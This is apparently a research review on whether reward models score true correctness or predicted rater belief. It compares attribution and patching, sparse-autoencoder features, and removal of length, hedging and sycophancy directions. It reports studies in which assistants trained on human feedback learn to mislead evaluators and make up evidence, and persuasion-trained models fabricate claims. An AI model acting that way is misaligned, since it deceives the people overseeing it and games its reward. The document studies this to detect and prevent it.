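A model of the rater's beliefs isn't necessarily a fault in a reward model. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose using one to interpret feedback correctly. They describe an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Some evaluators approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it looked like a grasp. Someone who knew what they believed could count their approval as support for grasping the ball rather than for holding the hand in front of it.

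In Lang and Forré's formal version, an output has features, each present to some extent, and the rater attaches a value to each feature:

feedback = Σ (believed extent of feature × value of feature)

true worth = Σ (actual extent of feature × value of feature)

Given the feedback and the beliefs, one can solve the first equation for the values and substitute them into the second. Suppose a rater gives 4 to a friendly program and 3 to a curt one, and believes that both work. Then working is worth 3 and friendliness is worth 1. If the friendly program doesn't work because of a bug the rater missed, its true worth is 1, but an ordinary reward model would learn to give it 4.

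Sometimes the feedback doesn't determine the value of each feature. If the rater believes that every friendly program works and every curt one fails, scores of 4 for friendly programs and 0 for curt ones show only that the values of working and friendliness add up to 4. Working could be worth 3 and friendliness 1, or the other way round, so the friendly program with the bug could be worth 1 or 3. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears if linear combinations of the rater's beliefs about the outputs they see cover all the feature combinations that can occur.

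Nobody has a full list of the features that people use, so the two researchers require only a richer set from which a linear map can recover the rater's features. They suggest building this set from the internal representations of large pretrained models. Their work is theoretical, and the proposal still needs an experimental test. The correction also requires the output's actual features, so something has to detect the bug that the rater missed. A reward model with readable features for correctness and rater belief could supply both, even if its score tracked only the rater's beliefs.

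## Whether the score depends on the correctness signal

A reward model can represent correctness, rater belief or both without its score depending on either. Researchers can calculate how much each part of the network contributes to the score, or they can change a part and measure how the score changes. The calculation takes little compute and is nearly exact, but only changing a part tests whether the score depends on it, and the two methods can produce very different results.

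### Splitting the score into contributions

In the networks that developers turn into reward models, each layer adds its output to a running total instead of replacing what came before. A layer has two blocks. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes the information at a single token. If e is the initial encoding of the final token, and a and m are the outputs of the two blocks, the last-layer activations are

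h = e + Σ (a_ℓ + m_ℓ),

where the sum runs over all layers ℓ. Substituting this into r = w·h + b gives

r = w·e + Σ (w·a_ℓ + w·m_ℓ) + b.

Each term is a single number, and the terms add up to the score. A model with 32 layers has 64 block terms. To explain why one output scores higher than another, we can subtract the second output's terms from the first's, which cancels b. For example, if a correct program scores 4, a buggy version scores 1, and the MLP in layer 30 contributes 2.5 to the first score and 0.5 to the second, that block accounts for two points of the three-point difference.

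Llama-based reward models rescale h to a standard size just before the final weighted sum. For a single output, this divides every term by the same number, so the shares still add up to the score. But the divisor depends on all of h, so it differs between outputs, and editing a block changes it. Nadaf leaves the rescaling out of the layer-by-layer terms and accepts a small inconsistency.

A sparse autoencoder allows a finer split. If feature i has strength f_i and a fixed direction d_i, the score becomes

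r ≈ Σ f_i (w·d_i) + constant.

The number w·d_i is how much the score rises for each unit of feature i, and computing it doesn't require running the reward model. If a feature for "handles empty lists" has w·d_i = 0.4 and a strength of 2, it adds 0.8 to the score. The formula is approximate because the autoencoder doesn't reproduce h perfectly. It also assumes that the dictionary describes the last layer. For a dictionary trained on layer 12, w·d_i covers only the part of the feature that reaches the last layer unchanged, and misses whatever later layers compute from the feature. Nadaf's library includes this calculation, but Nadaf lists applying it to a trained dictionary as future work.

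### A contribution is not a cause

Suppose a block in layer 10 detects the bug with equal values and records it in a direction at right angles to w, so its contribution to the score is zero. The MLP in layer 30 responds to this record by adding −3 along w, and the decomposition assigns the whole penalty to layer 30. If researchers replace layer 10's output with the one from the correct program, the record disappears, layer 30 adds nothing, and the score rises by 3. Selecting blocks by their contribution would therefore exclude the layer 10 block, even though the penalty depends on it.

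A block can also make a large contribution to the score yet have no effect when removed. For example, a block in layer 29 might contribute 2 points, but if it is removed, a block in layer 31 supplies those 2 points instead. A contribution doesn't show what information it carries, either. Layer 30 could subtract 3 points because the program has a bug or because a rater would probably notice one.

Patching directly measures how a block's activations affect the score. Copying the activations from the run on the worse output into the run on the better one tests whether the high score depends on that block. Copying them in the other direction tests whether the block alone is enough to raise the low score.

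### Attribution and patching in two reward models

Nadaf compared the two methods on the Skywork model described earlier and on ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1, which combines 19 scores with weights that depend on the request. The decomposition used about 695 pairs of outputs per model, including 200 for correctness. The last layers contributed most. For each kind of pair that Nadaf lists, the final MLP was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of 200 pairs. In the Skywork model, the gap between the two outputs along w reached half its final size only about 90% of the way through the network.

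Nadaf then patched all 64 blocks for three pairs, each of a different kind, and calculated the rank correlation between the size of each block's contribution and the size of its patching effect. A correlation of 1 would mean both methods rank the blocks in the same order.

| Pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
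| mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

On the Skywork helpfulness pair, the last three MLPs made the largest contributions (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91). The first two MLPs had the largest patching effects (30.31 and 11.53), followed by the first attention block (6.09). On the correctness pair, attention blocks in layers 9, 11 and 14 had the largest effects.

Each correlation comes from a single pair, so the exact values mean little. Some of the disagreement may also come from the patching procedure. Nadaf reports near-zero patching effects for the late MLPs and suggests that parallel routes compensate for them. Compensation can't explain the result for the final MLP, because only the rescaling and the weighted sum come after it. Swapping its output at the final token should change the score by about the difference between its two contributions. A likelier explanation is that the library copies activations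 only at positions that both outputs have. If the donor output is shorter, the final token keeps its own activations, and patching the last MLP doesn't change the score.

The early effects also look odd. Replacing every activation with those from the other output would change the score by exactly the gap between the two outputs' scores, which averaged 6.4 on Skywork's helpfulness pairs. An effect of 30.31 from one block suggests that the patched network was in a state that neither output would produce. The broader conclusion that contributions are a poor guide to causes doesn't depend on these numbers, because it follows from how layers build on one another.

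Nadaf also extracted directions for six concepts, including confidence and hedging, by comparing activations for contrasting outputs. Adding any of the six to the Skywork model's activations raised its score. The score rose by 0.77 per unit of confidence and 0.71 per unit of hedging, even though the two concepts are close to opposites. The extracted directions probably share something else that the model rewards, such as a feature of how the contrasting examples were worded. The library's behavioural tests support this explanation, since the Skywork model gave confidently worded answers lower scores than hedged ones. But those tests use only three pairs for length, two each for confidence, formatting and agreement with the user, and one for repetition.

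The increases were almost perfectly proportional to the amount added, which Nadaf takes as a strong sign that the model represents the agreement concept as a direction. They were also all between 2.8 and 3.0 times the cosine between the concept's direction and w. If a direction is added close to the end of the network, the formula w·h + b guarantees both results whatever the direction represents. The experiment therefore adds little evidence beyond the cosines.

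### What feature labels can establish

Zhang and colleagues designed a reward model in which a feature's contribution to the score is also its causal effect. They place a sparse autoencoder's encoder halfway up a language model, discard the layers above it, and compute the score as a weighted sum of the feature strengths. No later layer can alter a feature's effect, so changing its strength by one unit changes the score by exactly its weight. When they multiplied the weight of one safety feature, scores for the preferred answers to safety requests rose, while scores for other outputs hardly changed. The design does not obviously reduce accuracy. Their 4-billion-parameter version scored 73.6 on a standard benchmark, against 71.8 for a Skywork model about twice its size.

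To know what the score depends on in such a model, we need to know what the features represent. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o describe each feature from texts that activate it, and they list factual accuracy among the qualities that positively weighted features reflect. A positive weight on a feature labeled "accurate" doesn't establish that the reward model tracks quality, because a feature that stands for rater belief could get the same label. Suppose that the feature does stand for rater belief, and that 5% of the outputs that raters accept are wrong. A sample of 20 such outputs has a 36% chance of containing no wrong ones, in which case "accurate" and "raters would think it accurate" describe the sample equally well. If the sample does contain a wrong output, GPT-4o can tell the two descriptions apart only by noticing a mistake that raters missed.

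Agreement between human and AI labellers doesn't remove the problem. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for safety features in reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. They ranked 16,384 features by how differently they responded to chosen and rejected outputs, had GPT-4o rate the top ones from 1 to 5 for relevance to safety, and kept 32 that got a 5. On 500 randomly chosen features, GPT-4o and human annotators gave the same rating more than 80% of the time. This is good evidence that the features concern safety as people see it, but when the label is correctness, the same persuasive explanation could fool both a human annotator and GPT-4o.

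Shi and colleagues tested their features by using them to select training data. When they reversed the labels on the pairs with the strongest safety signal, new reward models trained on the changed data were much worse at safety but barely different on ordinary chat. The features therefore identify the pairs from which reward models learn safety. The experiment doesn't show that the original model's score depends on the features, because the researchers never changed them inside that model.

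Labels can be wrong even for simple features. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature whose automatic label is "sections highlighting key features or attributes of items or concepts". Its strongest examples include a staff introduction and advertisements for houses, which share the pair of asterisks that marks bold text. A feature labelled "correct, well-tested code" might similarly respond to a heading that reads "Tests".

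In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) found a confound of this kind in features that seemed to mark good reasoning. They trained an autoencoder on the activations of a language model reading 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions from reinforcement learning. A small set of features separated the two groups cleanly, but 99% of the high-reward solutions contained a boxed final answer, compared with 69% of the low-reward ones. Length, a boxed answer and a properly closed reasoning section together predicted the group with an AUROC of 0.70, though this varied widely between test splits. A classifier that used only the text reached 0.75 on held-out solutions. The researchers conclude that the features mostly marked whether a solution was complete. The activations came from a language model, not a reward model,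 but comparing chosen with rejected outputs in a reward model carries the same risk. Raters reject unfinished programs, and unfinished programs rarely work, so completeness correlates with both rater belief and correctness.

Better examples, such as persuasive buggy programs and plain correct ones, would help more than better labels.

### Switching features off

Sun and colleagues wrote 500 pairs of responses with identical content, one with Markdown formatting (headings, bold text and lists) and one without. In each of six Llama-based reward models, they found the ten features that responded most consistently to formatting, mostly in the first few layers, and set them to zero. They tested the models on a benchmark that includes hard pairs, where the wrong answer has the better presentation, and easy pairs, where the right one does. Average accuracy rose from 46.2% to 53.5% on the hard pairs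 and fell from 88.1% to 83.0% on the easy pairs. Accuracy fell by only one point on pairs where both answers had the same style.

The scores therefore depended on these features, which reflect presentation, not content. Suppressing the features shrank the accuracy gap between hard and easy pairs from 41.9 points to 29.5, so about 70% of it remained. Sun and colleagues say that suppression eliminates format-based differences, but if presentation no longer mattered, accuracy on the two kinds of pairs should be about equal. Other features for formatting, or other differences in style, may account for the remaining gap.

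The experiment also included a control in which the activations passed through the autoencoder with no feature removed. This alone changed scores by 0.65 to 1.14 on average, depending on the layer, and the error was much larger beyond the first ten layers. Anyone removing a feature should therefore measure the effect against the reconstructed score, not the original one. This matters most for correctness, because a correctness signal is likely to be in the middle and late layers, where the dictionaries, which came from the base language model, fit the reward models worst.

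*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) studies an intervention closer to persuasiveness. It adds a sentence such as "This response is helpful and safe for general users" to the worse output and a warning to the better one. In one example, the reward model initially scored the correct date for the signing of the Declaration of Independence, August 2, 1776, above the popular but wrong answer, July 4. The added sentences reversed the order. The paper kept only pairs that the model initially ordered correctly, so the example doesn't show how often reward models score correct answers above popular mistakes. The reversal also doesn't distinguish the two hypotheses from reliance on surface cues, because the added sentences might also persuade a rater.

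The paper then suppressed the features that these additions activated unusually strongly. In a Skywork model based on Llama, this restored the right order for 25% of the reversed pairs from a harmlessness dataset, but it also reversed 16% of the pairs that the model had ordered correctly without the additions. The suppressed features were at most part of the cause. A second method restored 81% by training a correction from the features and adding it to the score. This is a better repair but weaker evidence about the original model, because a trained correction can use information that did not affect the original score.

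### Holding rater belief fixed

None of these interventions shows whether a correctness signal affects the score directly or by changing the rater's predicted belief. Suppose Y is 1 if a program is correct, P is 1 if it has a persuasive explanation, and the predicted belief B is 1 if either is true. Each is otherwise 0. One reward model tracks belief and scores the program 3B, while another tracks quality and scores it 3Y. We start from a program with a bug and no persuasive explanation, so Y, P and B are all 0 and both models give it a score of 0.

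If we set Y to 1 and let everything else change in response, B also becomes 1, because correct programs convince the rater. Both scores rise to 3, so this experiment doesn't distinguish the models. If we set Y to 1 but hold B at 0, the belief tracker's score stays at 0 and the quality tracker's rises to 3. The table also includes the reverse experiment and a mixed model whose score is Y + 2B.

| Intervention | Belief tracker, 3B | Quality tracker, 3Y | Mixed, Y + 2B |
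|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| set Y to 1, let B follow | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **set Y to 1, hold B at 0** | **0** | **3** | **1** |
| **set B to 1, hold Y at 0** | **3** | **0** | **2** |

The bold rows also recover the weights of the mixed model.

Editing the text usually produces only the second row. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) changes the final answers of mathematics solutions from right to wrong or wrong to right, and checks whether the score moves in the expected direction. Failing this test shows a problem with the reward model, but a model that passes might track either quality or predicted rater belief, since a rater would often notice a final answer that contradicts the working above it.

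Researchers can hold B fixed with text alone by using an explanation so persuasive that raters accept the program whether or not it works, which keeps B at 1. Correcting the bug then leaves the belief tracker's score at 3 and raises the quality tracker's from 0 to 3. This is the simplest version of the test, and researchers should run it wherever they can. It requires programs whose correctness is known and good evidence that the explanation fools raters, so it is limited to outputs that people can check.

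The internal version replaces Y and B with the network's own estimates, q and b. It has four steps:

1. Run the reward model on the plain buggy program and save the activations that carry b.
2. Run it on the corrected program and save the activations that carry q.
3. Run it on the buggy program again and insert the saved q. Wherever later layers would update b in response, put back the values from step 1.
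4. Compare the score with the one from step 1.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) defines a counterfactual as what the output would have been if one variable had been different and all other external factors had stayed the same. The experiment follows this definition. The third step is necessary because q partly causes b. Without that step, the experiment would be the same as the one in the second row of the table.

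Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a general formula for inserting one variable:

h_new = A⁻¹[(I − D) A h_target + D A h_donor].

Here A rewrites the activations so that each variable has its own coordinates, D selects the coordinates of the variable to replace, I − D keeps the others, and A⁻¹ converts the result back. Suppose the coordinates after applying A are correctness, predicted rater belief and everything else, and their values are (0, 0, 5) for the buggy program and (1, 1, 6) for the corrected one. Replacing only the buggy program's first coordinate with the corrected program's gives (1, 0, 5), which represents the program as correct and the rater as rejecting it.

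### When the two signals overlap

The test requires the model's representations of output quality (q) and predicted rater belief (b) to be separable. Sturgeon and colleagues' results suggest that they can be, while Steele and colleagues' suggest that a network may represent both in the same place. No one has yet isolated rater belief in a production reward model, so the test probably hasn't been tried on one.

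Overlap makes the edit larger. Suppose that one unit vector reads correctness from the activations, another reads rater belief, and the cosine between them is c. The smallest change that raises the correctness reading by 1 and leaves the belief reading alone has length

1 / √(1 − c²).

The length is 1 if the vectors are at right angles, 2.3 if their cosine is 0.9, and 7.1 if it is 0.99. Probes trained on ordinary programs may well have a high cosine, because raters are right about most of those programs. The sample with equal numbers of all four combinations of Y and B should lower the cosine, unless the network itself represents Y and B in similar directions.

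If the test doesn't fully separate q from b, it can misidentify either kind of model. If step 3 blocks only 70% of the change in b, the belief tracker's score rises by 0.9, and it looks like a mixed model. If the activations that carry b also carry q, restoring them blocks both, so the quality tracker's score stays at 0 and it looks like a belief tracker. Researchers can detect the first error by training a separate probe for b on a later layer and checking whether its reading changed. They can detect the second by running the reverse experiment, changing b while holding q fixed, which should strongly affect a belief tracker's score but not a quality tracker's. If neither intervention changes the score but changing both variables together does, the method has failed to separate them.

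It also helps to test random changes of the same size as the correctness edit. If they move the score just as much, the edit's effect comes from its size and not from correctness.

### Activations that no text would produce

Editing a network's activations can put it in a state that it never reaches on its own, and its response to that state may reveal nothing about how it normally works. Suppose the natural activations fill a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. Grant and colleagues prove that for almost any shape, enough swaps of this kind will produce a point outside it. They also tested three common methods in real networks: adding an average difference between two groups, reconstructing activations with a sparse autoencoder, and swapping part of the activations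 using the formula above. All three produced activations that differed measurably from natural ones.

In the last layer of a reward model, a change at right angles to w has no effect on the score, however unnatural it is (apart from any effect on the rescaling). Changes in earlier layers are riskier, because later layers can respond to them in ways that ordinary text never triggers. Grant and colleagues construct a small network that puts inputs into class A if any of three units switches on. Natural members of A switch on the first or second unit, and no natural input switches on the third. When they add the average difference between A and B to a member of B, the network changes its answer to A, which seems to confirm that the direction represents the class. But the third unit alone caused the change. In a reward model, an edit towards "correct" could likewise raise the score through a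 computation that no correct program triggers.

Sun and colleagues' comparison with a cruder method may be a practical example. They subtracted the average difference between formatted and plain text from the activations, instead of switching off features. Average accuracy fell to between 48 and 60% in all six models, which they attribute to formatting and content being entangled. In two of the models, however, accuracy fell to about 20% on easy pairs and rose to about 81% on hard ones, so the less polished answer usually scored higher. The method subtracts the same amount whether or not a response has formatting, and repeats this at several layers. It seems to have shifted the activations of plain responses well beyond the normal range for plain text, which is a different fault from entanglement. Researchers who remove directions for length, hedging or agreement should check for the same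 overshoot.

The test with belief held fixed is especially prone to this problem because it creates a combination that is rare in training data. The combination does occur, though. The programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' study failed to recognise about a quarter of the correct assertions, so it should be possible to collect correct programs that raters tend to reject. Grant and colleagues average the activations of natural inputs that have the desired values, then train the method to bring its edits close to that average. In one experiment on a 7-billion-parameter language model, this made the edited activations more natural without making the intervention less accurate. In a small artificial network, it also made the learned coordinates work better on classes they had not been trained on.

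For a reward model, researchers could compare each edited state with the activations of plain correct programs that raters reject. Nadaf's library has a simpler check. It measures how far a patched state is from natural ones, relative to their usual variation, and flags large effects from distant states as suspect. Neither check guarantees that an edit works through the model's usual computation, because a state can be close to natural ones and still activate a unit the model doesn't normally use. Grant and colleagues show that an edit can be harmless in one context and change the answer in another, so a result from a few programs may not hold for the rest.

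## Telling correctness apart from persuasiveness

Persuasive explanations cause many of the mistakes raters make about output quality. A reward model whose score tracks quality should therefore compute correctness independently of persuasiveness. Its activations should represent the two separately, so that a probe can detect correctness even among programs with equally persuasive explanations. The two representations should also have separate causes, so that fixing a bug changes the representation of correctness but rewriting the explanation doesn't. Fixing the bug should also raise the score whether the explanation is plain or polished.

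### The two-by-two design

Researchers can test all of this with four outputs per request: a correct program and a buggy one, each paired with a plain explanation and with a persuasive one. Suppose a reward model gives them these invented scores.

| | Plain explanation | Persuasive explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy program | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Correct program | 3.0 | 3.5 |

Fixing the bug adds 2.0 when the explanation is plain and 1.0 when it is persuasive. The average, 1.5, is the main effect of correctness. Persuasiveness adds 1.5 to the buggy program and 0.5 to the correct one, so its main effect is 1.0. The interaction is the difference between the two effects of fixing the bug, 1.0 − 2.0 = −1.0. A persuasive explanation therefore halves the penalty for the bug, from 2.0 to 1.0.

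The next table gives the same three numbers for some idealised scores. As before, Y is 1 for a correct program, P is 1 for a persuasive explanation, and the rater's belief B is 1 if either Y or P is 1.

| Score follows | Formula | Correctness effect | Persuasiveness effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| quality | 3Y | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| belief of an easily persuaded rater | 3B | 1.5 | 1.5 | −3 |
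| style alone | 3P | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| quality plus a taste for polish | 2Y + P | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A main effect of persuasiveness could come from raters' taste as easily as from their beliefs. Its interaction with correctness is more informative, because a fooled rater stops penalising the bug. The invented scores fit the mixture 1 + Y + B + 0.5P, and the interaction of −1 comes entirely from B. If the four scores are independent and have equal variance, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of a main effect, so measuring it with the same precision takes four times as many requests. A score that flattens near its maximum would also produce a negative interaction, even if belief played no part.

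The same arithmetic applies to a probe's reading. Only the correctness effect should be large if the probed variable represents correctness, whereas all three effects should appear if it represents the belief of an easily persuaded rater.

The design fails if the correct programs also differ in style from the buggy ones. As with probes, a classifier given only style features can check for this. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a test set for reward models, runs this check on its preferred and rejected responses. The classifiers reached at most 65% accuracy, so a small difference in style remained. It also checks that reward models' preferences persist when the responses are paraphrased.

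### Rewrites that change more than the style

Writing thousands of outputs by hand is slow, so researchers usually ask a language model to rewrite existing ones. These rewrites usually change more than the intended property. A model asked to make an explanation more persuasive may also correct typos, add information or mention the bug.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, propose a correction for this. They want to know how much the score R would change, on average, if an output gained some attribute and nothing else changed. Comparing an output with its rewrite gives the wrong answer if the rewriter also makes other changes. They therefore rewrite twice, first removing the attribute and then restoring it, and compare the two rewrites:

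effect ≈ average of [R(rewrite of the rewrite) − R(rewrite)].

For outputs that lack the attribute at the start, the order is reversed. Unintended changes should affect both rewrites about equally and so cancel.

One test of double rewriting used film reviews, with typos added only to reviews that began with a vowel. The typos should have lowered the reward model's score, and the first letter should have had no effect. When GPT-4o rewrote a review to begin with a consonant, it also fixed the typos. In one example, the original scored −7.6, the rewrite scored −5.6, and a second rewrite, which began with a vowel again, also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with its rewrite suggests that an initial vowel lowers the score by 2.0 points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct estimate of zero. Over the whole dataset, the estimate from double rewriting stayed near zero regardless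 of the number of typos, but the other estimates drifted away from zero.

Reber and colleagues also applied the method to several leading reward models. Length appeared to have a much larger effect when they simply compared long and short outputs than when they used double rewriting, and they suggest that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of such simple comparisons.

The proof that the method works assumes that unintended changes are equally likely in both directions, and that their effect on the score doesn't depend on the attribute. Both assumptions are doubtful for programs. A model might notice and fix a bug while writing a confident walk-through, but probably not while shortening an explanation. And if a change of style sometimes changes correctness, the second assumption rules out an interaction between style and correctness, one of the things the two-by-two design is supposed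 to measure.

A simple precaution is to rewrite only the explanation and leave the code untouched, so that the program's correctness can't change. Double rewriting can deal with other differences, such as typos and length. Someone still has to check that the persuasive version doesn't disclose the bug.

### Removing length and hedging from five reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, in *One Bias After Another*, looked for directions that represent style in five reward models and removed them. Three models came from Skywork, one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and the last was an older model built on DeBERTa, a smaller network. For each property they fitted a difference-of-means probe to the last-layer activations, scaled it to length 1, and projected out the resulting direction p:

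h_new = h − (p·h)p.

Only the weighted sum comes after this step, so the new score is

r_new = r − (p·h)(w·p).

The edit therefore has the same effect as leaving the activations alone and replacing the reward direction w with w − (w·p)p. This avoids the problem of unnatural activations, but the experiment can't show how earlier layers compute correctness or style.

For the length test, a language model wrote three answers to each problem in GSM8K, a set of school math problems. One was wrong (184 words on average), one was correct (171 words), and one was a lengthened version of the correct answer (477 words). The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the wrong one, before and after removing the length direction.

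| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Long correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen, 0.6 billion parameters | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen, 8 billion | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama, 8 billion | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama, 8 billion | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

The DeBERTa model's 83.7% reflects answer length rather than skill at mathematics. Its score hardly depended on correctness, and it did no better than chance when the answers were of similar length. The four newer models had the opposite bias, probably because their developers had trained them not to favour long answers. Removing the direction closed about three-quarters of the gap between concise and long answers in three of them, and about a quarter in Skywork-Llama.

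In the newer models, accuracy on concise answers hardly changed, which is decent evidence that their scores depend on correctness through something other than the length direction. But the design doesn't include long wrong answers, so we can't calculate the interaction between length and correctness. The lengthened answers may also contain new mistakes, in which case part of the penalty was justified.

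The hedging test used both correct and incorrect answers from four question sets, each phrased as "The answer is X" and as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". Hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. On multiple-choice mathematics problems, Skywork-Llama preferred a hedged correct answer to a direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time. Removing the hedging direction raised this to 68.1% and brought the average hedging penalty in every model to between −3.6 and 1.8 points.

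After the removal, the models still scored direct answers above hedged ones in some cases. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, Skywork-Llama scored the direct version of the correct answer higher 65% of the time on questions it got right, but 34% of the time on questions it got wrong. Before the removal, it did so about 99% of the time in both groups. Fein and colleagues conclude that the strength of the preference now depends on the model's true uncertainty. But part of the difference could be a selection effect. A model gets a question right partly because the direct wording of the correct answer happens to score well, which also helps the direct version beat the hedged one.

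None of the removals did much harm on a general benchmark. Average accuracy was 70.1% at the start, 70.1% without the hedging direction and 69.3% without the length direction. But the hedging direction seems to represent more than hedging. In one Skywork model, removing it shrank the average lead of good outputs over bad ones from 20.2 to 5.2, so by the formula for r_new, it had supplied about three-quarters of the lead on ordinary outputs. Fein and colleagues interpret such shrinkage as the removal of spurious differences. Another possibility is that direct answers differ from hedged ones in much the same direction as good outputs differ from bad ones, and that the remaining quarter of the lead was enough to rank the outputs.

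A related experiment supports the second reading for some models. The researchers added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to correct answers, and measured how well the rating that the reward model scored highest predicted whether the model got the question right. In the larger Skywork-Qwen model, removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. In Skywork-Llama, it lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, so the directions must have carried useful information about correctness in that model. Removing half as much left Skywork-Llama's correlation unchanged.

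### Agreement with a mistaken user

Sycophancy, or agreement with the user, was much harder to remove. Fein and colleagues selected questions that each reward model answered correctly by itself, then added a sentence in which the user suggested a wrong answer. With that sentence added, the larger Skywork-Qwen favored the wrong answer on 23.7% of questions, Skywork-Llama on 30.8%, the smallest Skywork on 43.1%, AllenAI-Llama on 58.3% and DeBERTa on 63.3%. A single sentence from the user was therefore often enough to outweigh whatever signal the models had used to pick the right answer.

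The researchers then removed a direction for agreement. Wrong agreement fell in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. In all 17, helpful agreement (accepting a correct suggestion on a question the model would otherwise get wrong) also fell. For AllenAI-Llama on MMLU, wrong agreement fell from 50.0% to 36.2%, while helpful agreement fell from 82.6% to 37.2%. On the mathematics questions, the same model's wrong agreement rose from 75.6% to 88.7%.

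A further test suggests why. The researchers trained linear classifiers on the last-layer activations to distinguish agreement with a correct suggestion from agreement with an incorrect one. The AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.77, compared with 0.81 to 1.00 for hedging. Since every output in this test agrees with the user, the classifiers are in effect correctness probes, and their poor performance suggests that the last layer contains little easily readable information about correctness once the user has endorsed an answer. Correctness and agreement are entangled in the sense that the activations barely distinguish good agreement from bad, so no projection along one direction can separate them. An earlier layer or a non-linear probe might still do so.

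These reward models may be predicting a rater who shares the user's mistake, or they may be giving too much weight to the user's statement as evidence about the answer. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, make a good case for the second explanation in language models. They gave four frontier models questions with a false claim attached and varied who made the claim. The models adopted the claim more often when it came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user. When the user and a more trustworthy source endorsed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly followed the source. It also made little difference whether the models were told that the user or only a private grader would see the answer.

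Shapira and colleagues then set 1,000 weights to zero in each of two smaller models, choosing weights that supported agreement with a mistaken user. The models became less sycophantic, but also less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources. When the researchers repeated the selection using only examples with reliable sources, about a third of the chosen weights were the same, compared with 70 to 85% when they repeated the original selection with fresh examples. The reward models' loss of helpful agreement looks like the same trade-off.

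Deference to the user is compatible with the quality hypothesis. A reward model may raise its own estimate of quality, q, too much when the user vouches for an answer. This makes the estimate less accurate, but the score still follows q.

The timing of sycophancy also suggests that raters' preferences are not its main cause. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured it at each stage of training in three families of open models. After the models had learned from example conversations, but before preference training, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. These were assistants rather than reward models, and people may have chosen the example conversations partly because they liked them, so the result doesn't exclude a contribution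 from rater belief.

A more direct test would be to train a reward model on labels from raters who have the answer key. These raters would not believe the user's mistake, so if the reward model still favored responses that agreed with the mistake, that preference could not come from predicting the raters' beliefs.

### Whether human feedback trains models to mislead

If scores follow persuasiveness more than correctness, assistants trained on them should become more convincing without becoming more accurate. Wen and colleagues reported this result in a programming task and in a second task that, unlike the first, used learned reward models. In the second task, an assistant answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers. One reward model was trained on judgements of such arguments, and the other on general chatbot preferences. People then had three minutes to judge each answer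 with the story in front of them.

After training with the general reward model, the share of answers people approved rose by 9.4 percentage points, but accuracy barely changed. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, and with the specialised reward model it rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. Both the original and the trained assistant made up evidence, but people found the trained assistant's more convincing. Assistants trained on true correctness as a control became more accurate and misled people far less often.

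Chandna and colleagues found a more serious problem here than in the programming study. The reward models scored answers without the story, and the specialised one had also been trained without it. The assistant had only the beginning of the story. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether this shortened text was enough to settle the question, and for 86 to 89% of the stories its answer was no. In their reruns of the original code, the assistant learned to give the same letter, whether A or B, about 98% of the time.

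A reward model that isn't given the story has almost no way to respond to correctness except through how the argument sounds. In the two-by-two design, its correctness effect would be close to zero whatever it had learned to track. The experiment therefore shows little about whether a reward model that can see the evidence follows quality or rater belief. The original team replied that it had set these limits deliberately, because real evaluators don't have time to check long texts either. Many raters do lack the time, but the people in the team's study at least had the story.

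The critique also has a gap, because missing text alone can't explain the original decline in accuracy. Accuracy rose in Chandna and colleagues' rerun with the full texts, but the rerun also used a newer model and different prompts. When they kept these changes and shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. An assistant at chance accuracy could also still be learning to persuade, and only a new human study would show whether it was. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, only that this experiment shows how strong the effect is in ordinary training.

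Rewarding a model for changing beliefs can give it an incentive to fabricate claims. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes models trained only to change a receiver's belief. With a stubborn receiver, they went from about one fabricated claim per game to more than six after 100 training steps. An assistant might behave similarly if its reward model tracked rater belief, but whether ordinary reward models do so is still in question.

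Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading programs from the assistant's activations. They adapted a probing method that had detected deliberately planted flaws in another model with an AUROC of 0.993, but it did little better than chance on their own model.

### Style as evidence, and raters who ignore it

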